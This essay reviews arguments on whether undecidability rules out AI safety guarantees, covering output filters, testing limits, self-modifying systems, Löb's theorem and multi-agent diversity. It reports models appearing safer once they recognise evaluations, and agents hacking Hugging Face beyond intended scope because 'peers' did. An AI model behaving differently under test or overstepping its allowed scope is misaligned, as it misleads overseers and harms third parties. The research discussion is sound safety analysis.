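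Amer and colleagues show that a filter can have a very low average error despite undecidability. For any policy and any fixed set of probabilities for the outputs, some finite list of texts accounts for more than 99.9% of the probability. A filter that passes the permitted texts on the list and blocks everything else never lets a forbidden text through, and it blocks a permitted one less than 0.1% of the time. A longer list can reduce the 0.1% to any smaller number above zero.

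This result supports the remark by Alfonseca and colleagues that people could make the error rate as low as they liked, which their own theorem did not establish. But the result proves only that such a filter exists. For an undecidable policy, no single algorithm can build the filter from every such list.

Even a low average rate of harmful outputs may be too high. If one output in a thousand is harmful, a system that answers a billion requests produces a million harmful answers. Showing by the same kind of test that the rate is below one in a billion would take about 3 billion tests without a failure. Großmann similarly warns that rare failures can add up to a substantial risk at large scale.

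The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble later use. An attacker looks for requests that cause failures instead of choosing them at random. Amer and colleagues put a lower limit on the resulting damage. If attackers account for a share α of all uses, succeed with probability σ, and cause a loss of at least λ when they succeed, the expected loss per use is at least α × σ × λ. If attackers account for 1% of uses, succeed 10% of the time, and cause a loss of at least £1,000 per success, the lower limit is £1 per use, however well the filter performs on average.

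The system may also behave differently during tests. Großmann cites a 2026 experiment in which Katharina Deckenbach and colleagues further trained models on texts describing how evaluations work. Those models refused harmful requests more often on safety benchmarks. This suggests that a model that can recognise a test may appear safer than it is.

According to Großmann, Agarwal also showed that a finite number of observations cannot in general certify that a system meets a requirement on an unlimited range of inputs. The answering system that says "no" to the first forty million questions is an example. Gumbau Mezquita describes Agarwal's approach as working out what statistical guarantees are still possible over such a range.

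Tests can establish more if people know something about the system's structure. For example, suppose we can prove that a network's score changes by at most 0.1 when each pixel changes by at most 1%. If one photograph scores at least 0.1 below the threshold, that single test covers all of the infinitely many photographs within 1% of it. Structure is also why 29 tests were enough for Schuurmans, although they don't provide a general way to tell whether his system will ever stop.

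## Systems that change themselves, and proposals that do without a guarantee

Research on transformers will help people control a future AI only if that AI is a transformer and remains one. Alfonseca and colleagues doubt that any restricted class of programs could include a machine able to solve the hardest problems. A capable system could also leave the class by rewriting itself or designing a successor.

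### Whether a useful system must be universal

Alfonseca and colleagues base this doubt on their claim that a machine able to help with problems such as epidemics would need to use a Turing-complete language and take the state of the world as input.

Writing a program in a Turing-complete language does not by itself make it impossible to verify, because people can write any program in such a language, including very simple ones. Programmers wrote most of the seL4 kernel in C, which is Turing-complete, and that did not prevent a proof.

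No machine receives the whole state of the world. A program that forecasts epidemics might receive the daily number of new cases in 200 countries over ten years, which is about 730,000 numbers. Even unlimited input would not rule out a proof, since the proof that column addition works covers numbers of every length. Proving what effects a system will have on the world is difficult because it requires an accurate mathematical model of disease, markets or the climate. Nobody has such a model, and solving the halting problem would not provide one.

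A useful system also probably doesn't have to be universal. Suppose a program has to divide ten million doses of vaccine among a hundred districts. It could simulate a year of the epidemic under each of a million plans and return the plan with the fewest deaths. Programmers can fix in advance how many times each loop runs, so this program always finishes and cannot imitate every Turing machine.

We can treat any other program similarly by adding a counter that stops it after 10^30 steps. A computer that took 10^18 steps per second would need about 32,000 years to reach that limit, so no user would notice it. In principle, then, people could give up universality without losing anything they would use.

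Limiting a program to 10^30 steps would do little to make it safer, because it could do almost anything people fear in far fewer. The seL4 microkernel also shows that people can prove useful things about a universal system. It matters more which of a system's outputs can affect the world, and whether anyone can judge them before they do.

This suggests a better version of the objection. Researchers can test a proposed drug in a laboratory and then in a clinical trial, so a system that only proposes drugs could be useful even if nobody trusted it. Nobody can run a similar trial of a twenty-year plan to end poverty in a country. If the most valuable outputs are those that people cannot check, a system limited to checkable outputs will lose much of its value. That would be a serious drawback, but it comes from the difficulty of forecasting what happens in a society, not from Turing's theorem.

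### Systems that rewrite themselves

Even if researchers find a way to make transformers safe, a capable transformer could design a different kind of system on which their method fails. AI already does much of the programming behind new AI systems. Anthropic said in June 2026 that its language model Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged in May.

In computability theory, a system that rewrites itself is still an ordinary program, because a universal machine can edit the program on its tape like any other data. However often the system rewrites itself, we can describe it as one fixed program with a changing record of its current version. A proof that holds whatever the record contains covers every version.

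The guarantees of the seL4 kernel hold for any program a user runs, including one that rewrites itself, because the program cannot change the kernel. Builders who want a lasting guarantee therefore need some part of the system that stays the same and is enough to prevent harm. If the system can copy itself to a computer that lacks this part, the guarantee no longer covers it.

### Theorems about self-improvement

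Gumbau Mezquita argues that nobody can certify that a system will stay safe while it keeps changing. He represents self-modification as a computable rule that takes the text of any program and always returns the text of its next version. A program counts as safe if the function it computes belongs to a chosen set.

His main theorem makes these assumptions:

- If two programs compute the same function, so do their next versions.
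- A program that never returns anything is unsafe, and so is its next version.
- At least one safe program has an unsafe next version.

He says that the rule preserves a program's status if the program and its next version are both safe or both unsafe. The theorem is that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the rule preserves that program's status.

The proof uses Rice's theorem. By the first assumption, whether the rule preserves a program's status depends only on the function that the program computes. The rule preserves the status of a program that never returns anything, because that program is unsafe before and after the change, but not the status of the safe program whose next version is unsafe. Having its status preserved is therefore a non-trivial property of a program, so it is undecidable by Rice's theorem.

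The first assumption excludes many realistic kinds of self-modification. When a system edits its own source code, the result may depend on how the code is written, so two programs that compute the same function could have quite different successors.

The proof is valid, but Gumbau Mezquita draws a stronger conclusion from it. He claims that even if we know a program is safe, no algorithm can decide whether its next version will be safe. One of his examples contradicts this. In that example, a program is safe if it returns an answer for every input. The rule for changing programs turns each one into a program that behaves as before on input 0 and never answers any other input. This rule meets all his assumptions, but it never produces a safe program, so we always know that the next version will be unsafe. The undecidable question is whether the current program is safe.

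Some other rules do cause the problem he describes. Suppose a harmless program answers question 0 with the description of a Turing machine T and answers "no" to every other question. The rule produces a next version that runs T for n steps when it receives question n. This version does harm if T has halted by then, and otherwise answers as before. The current program is safe whatever T is, but the next version is safe if and only if T never halts.

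A single system can cause the same difficulty if it never stops changing. Suppose we number all the Turing machines, and version t of the system uses machine number t in this way. No algorithm can then decide, for every t, whether version t is safe.

Gumbau Mezquita also concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate of safety. This does not follow either. Suppose version t of a system answers every question with the number t. The system's behaviour changes at every step, but obviously no version will ever send a signal to open a floodgate.

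A more useful example is the wrapper that blocks harmful outputs, because the program inside it can change forever while the wrapper stays the same. The theorem assumes that the rule for changing programs makes at least one safe program unsafe, so it does not cover such a system. Careful builders would look for a rule that keeps every safe program safe.

Gumbau Mezquita grants that his theorem doesn't apply if builders let the system change itself only in certain ways, but he says the system then loses some of its capacity to improve itself. How much it loses depends on which changes the builders forbid, and a wrapper doesn't forbid any changes.

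He also considers having one AI supervise another. He argues that a supervisor must be as expressive as the system it supervises, so it needs its own supervisor, and so on without end. But he assumes that every supervisor in the series rewrites itself. The last one could instead be a short, fixed program that checks proofs. It would not need to analyze the system below it, because that system would have to supply the proofs.

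Suppose testers ask version t of a system the questions from 0 to t, and each version answers those questions correctly and all later ones wrongly. The system gets a perfect score in every round, but no version is safe. He also proves that for any testing scheme that meets two conditions, some series of unsafe versions passes every round. The scheme must always pass a system whose answers are all correct, and it must judge each version only by its answers to a finite set of questions chosen by a computable method.

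Testers would quickly catch this particular system if they chose questions at random between 0 and 2t, because about half of the answers would be wrong. But a system that gave only one wrong answer among a billion questions would probably pass the same test.

### Changes that carry a proof

A system can write its next version without running it, submit that version with a proof that it meets a safety specification, and keep running the old version until a checker approves the proof. This applies proof-carrying code to each change. If the first version is safe and the specification captures what people mean by safe, every version the system runs will be safe.

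The checker guarantees safety by rejecting any change that comes without a valid proof, even if the change is harmless. The system may therefore miss some improvements, or stop improving altogether.

Gumbau Mezquita objects that the system has to wait for every check, which could be a disadvantage if competitors do not wait. He also says that checking each change does not remove the undecidability, because the check has no general guarantee of being correct. But the checker only has to verify a finished proof, which is decidable.

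### Löb's theorem and trust in a successor

In 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described a harder problem, which arises if the system plans to build a successor that will use proofs to make its own decisions. Suppose an agent takes an action only after proving from a set of axioms A that the action is safe, and it plans to build a faster successor that will follow the same rule with the same axioms.

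Before it builds the successor, the agent must prove that everything the successor does will be safe. The agent can prove that the successor will take only actions that A proves safe. To conclude that those actions are safe, it also needs the principle that any action A proves safe is safe. We might expect the agent to accept this principle readily, since it relies on A for all its own decisions.

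A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 is an obstacle here. It applies to any set of axioms A that a program can list and that is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. For any statement X, if A proves "if A proves X, then X", then A also proves X.

The theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which says that no consistent set of axioms of this kind can prove its own consistency:

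1. Suppose A proves "if A proves X, then X".
2. Add "X is false" to A as a new axiom. The larger set of axioms proves that A does not prove X.
3. If "X is false" led to a contradiction in A, that would be a proof of X in A. The larger set can carry out this reasoning too, so it proves its own consistency.
4. By Gödel's theorem, the larger set is therefore inconsistent. So "X is false" does lead to a contradiction in A, which means that A proves X.

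Let X be the statement that some action is safe. The agent can prove the principle for that action only if A already proves that the action is safe. If the agent could prove the principle for every action, A would prove that every action is safe. So if A proves only true statements and some actions are dangerous, the agent cannot prove the principle for every action. It would have to check the successor's decisions one by one in advance, which defeats the purpose of building a successor.

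The agent can trust a successor that uses weaker axioms. If the agent's axioms are A plus "everything that A proves is true", it can approve a successor that uses only A. But that successor could not approve another that also uses A. If we add a hundred such assumptions, one on top of another, and each successor gives up one, the series ends after a hundred successors.

A limit on the length of proofs also removes the obstacle in theory. Suppose the successor may act only on proofs of at most a million symbols. For any statement, the agent could check every possible proof within that limit. It would either find a proof of the statement or establish that there is none, and in both cases it could prove the principle for that statement. But there are far too many possible proofs to check in practice.

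A more practical solution is to change what the agent has to prove. Löb's theorem does not prevent it from proving that its successor will never act without a valid proof from A that the action is safe, because this depends only on how the successor's code works. If every new version must keep this check, the system can pass it on to any number of successors. People who believe that A proves only true statements can then conclude that every version will act safely, even though the system cannot prove this from A. If a fixed wrapper prevents the harm, safety doesn't depend on how the successor reasons.

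### Making AI safer without making it safe

Other authors accept that nobody can guarantee an advanced AI's safety and ask what people should do instead. Roman Yampolskiy argues that people can make AI safer but never completely safe. Alfonseca and colleagues quote his 2012 advice never to let an AI out of confinement "regardless of circumstances".

According to Gumbau Mezquita, Yampolskiy introduced the term "unverifiability" in 2017 for the limits on fully verifying proofs, software and the behaviour of intelligent agents. One of these limits is a regress, because to be certain that a verifier works, we need a second verifier to check it, and then a third to check the second.

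This regress would exist even if the halting problem were solvable, because people overlook mistakes and hardware fails. It also applies to calculators and to seL4, which people rely on anyway because many people have checked them and the remaining risk is small. In this sense nothing is completely safe, so it matters more how much risk would remain with a superintelligence and whether people could recover from a failure, and we can't infer either from undecidability.

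In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy also gives a short logical argument. Suppose an AI must carry out every order, and someone orders it to disobey. If it obeys, it disobeys, and if it disobeys, it obeys. So no AI can carry out every order. The contradiction is like the one program Q produces in the halting proof. But an AI that carried out every other order and answered this one with an error message would give people all the control they have any use for.

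Yampolskiy's practical advice can be sensible even if his impossibility arguments fail. Alfonseca and colleagues list several measures from Bostrom's work that could reduce the risk without a general predictor, such as limiting an AI's sensors and its means of acting, running it on slower hardware, or setting triggers that shut it down automatically. They warn that such measures can backfire, and that complete isolation would sacrifice the AI's benefits.

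### Many different AI systems

Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026), in *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, propose relying on many AI systems with different goals, such as producing the best outcomes, following moral rules or finding the truth. They hope this "agentic neurodivergence" will prevent any single system from becoming dominant. Hector Zenil, a co-author, had earlier studied computational irreducibility, which means that the quickest way to find out what a process will do is to let it run.

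Some researchers say they have proved that no one can fully control AI agents or force them to converge on the same behaviour, because deciding what the agents will do is equivalent to the halting problem. They conclude that misalignment is inevitable in sufficiently general AI.

*Neurodivergent Influenceability as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem* (2025), an earlier preprint by the same authors, argues informally from Gödel's theorem that a universal AI will encounter true statements that its formal framework cannot prove. It will then have to decide using rules of thumb or outside information, which may lead to unpredictable results. Anyone who tries to constrain the AI with a larger framework faces the same problem again.

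This does not show that misalignment is inevitable. An AI can decline to act on a statement it cannot prove. It can also be unpredictable in some ways but guaranteed never to do a particular kind of harm, as a computer running seL4 can be.

Even if the theorem did rule out perfect alignment, it would not favour diversity. One program can simulate any number of interacting programs, so undecidability affects groups of agents just as it affects single ones. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues recognise part of this when they say that a central system directing the agents would be another agent that nobody could fully control.

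The preprint by Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues therefore bases its case for diversity on a separate premise, that if agents are independent and have very different goals, the probability that all of them become harmful at once falls exponentially as their number grows. For example, if each of ten independent agents has a 10% chance of becoming harmful, the chance that all ten do so is one in ten billion.

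But the chance that at least one of them becomes harmful is about 65%. Whether the group is safer than a single agent depends on whether the others can stop the harmful one. The agents may also not be independent. If there is a 1% chance that a flaw in their shared training data makes them all harmful, adding more agents cannot bring the risk below 1%.

Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues tested their idea by having language models debate ten ethical topics, including euthanasia and the exploitation of the Earth. One group consisted of proprietary models, such as ChatGPT and LLaMA, and a human expert who tried to provoke them. The other consisted of open models, two of which, Mistral-OpenOrca and TinyLlama, had instructions to argue for subversive positions. Each debate ended after 50 comments, after 45 minutes, or when the participants had repeated themselves three times in a row. The researchers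 analysed 1,029 comments.

They used a language model to measure how similar the comments were in meaning and grouped similar ones into clusters. The open models produced more than 12 clusters and the proprietary models at most 5, according to the preprint. To detect changes of opinion, the researchers combined changes in meaning (weighted 40%), emotional tone (30%) and the estimated complexity of the text (30%). They found few such changes among the proprietary models and many among the open ones. The human had the most influence on LLaMA, and the subversive agents had the most influence on a model called openchat.

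The open group had two artificial provocateurs and the proprietary group had one human, so these results do not show that open models are naturally more diverse. The preprint suggests that the provocateurs are a likely reason for some of the differences between the groups. It also suggests that the similarities between the proprietary models may come from shared biases in their training data, which makes the assumption of independence less plausible.

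The debates measured what the models wrote about ethical questions. No agent tried to cause harm that the others had to stop, so the debates also did not test whether diversity prevents harm. If subversive agents can easily change the opinions of open models, this could be a weakness. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues say the variety makes a group more resilient but acknowledge that it requires more governance.

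Großmann gives other reasons to doubt that agents will keep each other in check. He cites a study by Shen and colleagues, who compared single AI systems with organisations of several agents, all built from models trained to follow the same ethical principles. The organisations did better on business goals but worse on ethical criteria.

He also quotes one of the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in 2026. The agent noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, but gave the other agents' participation as a reason to carry on: "peers doing it. We should continue". If agents often behave like this, the probability that they all become harmful will be much higher than a calculation that treats them as independent suggests.

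### Safety as continuing work

Großmann argues that people cannot solve alignment once and for all. He recommends that developers and institutions monitor how AI affects society, prepare to respond quickly, and hold the people who deploy AI agents accountable for what the agents do. For example, if AI agents begin to flood a government office with applications, the developers and the office should work together on a remedy.

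Undecidability supports only part of his case. He uses it to argue that no general procedure can certify alignment, and he says that Alfonseca and colleagues proved it undecidable at runtime whether an action will cause harm. But their proof concerns whole programs, not a monitor that judges each action as it comes.

His other arguments would hold even if every program's behaviour were decidable. He argues that human values differ between people and change over time, partly because of AI itself, so alignment has no single fixed target. He also argues that systems that behave well individually can cause harm together or through their effects on society. His example is software that sends more police to areas with more recorded crime. The extra police record more crime there, so the software sends even more police. People can know exactly what the program will output from any given data and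 still fail to foresee this cycle.

These arguments are enough to support his recommendations, which do not require perfect monitoring. An office can notice a flood of applications within days and limit how many it accepts. But this approach works only if people survive the first failures and have time to correct them.

Großmann criticises the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, for saying that people should stop developing AI until they have solved alignment. He worries that waiting for a solution that may never come will delay measures that society already needs. The institute, however, is worried about human extinction. Monitoring and resilience are good responses to failures that people can repair, but they cannot replace preventing a failure that nobody would survive.
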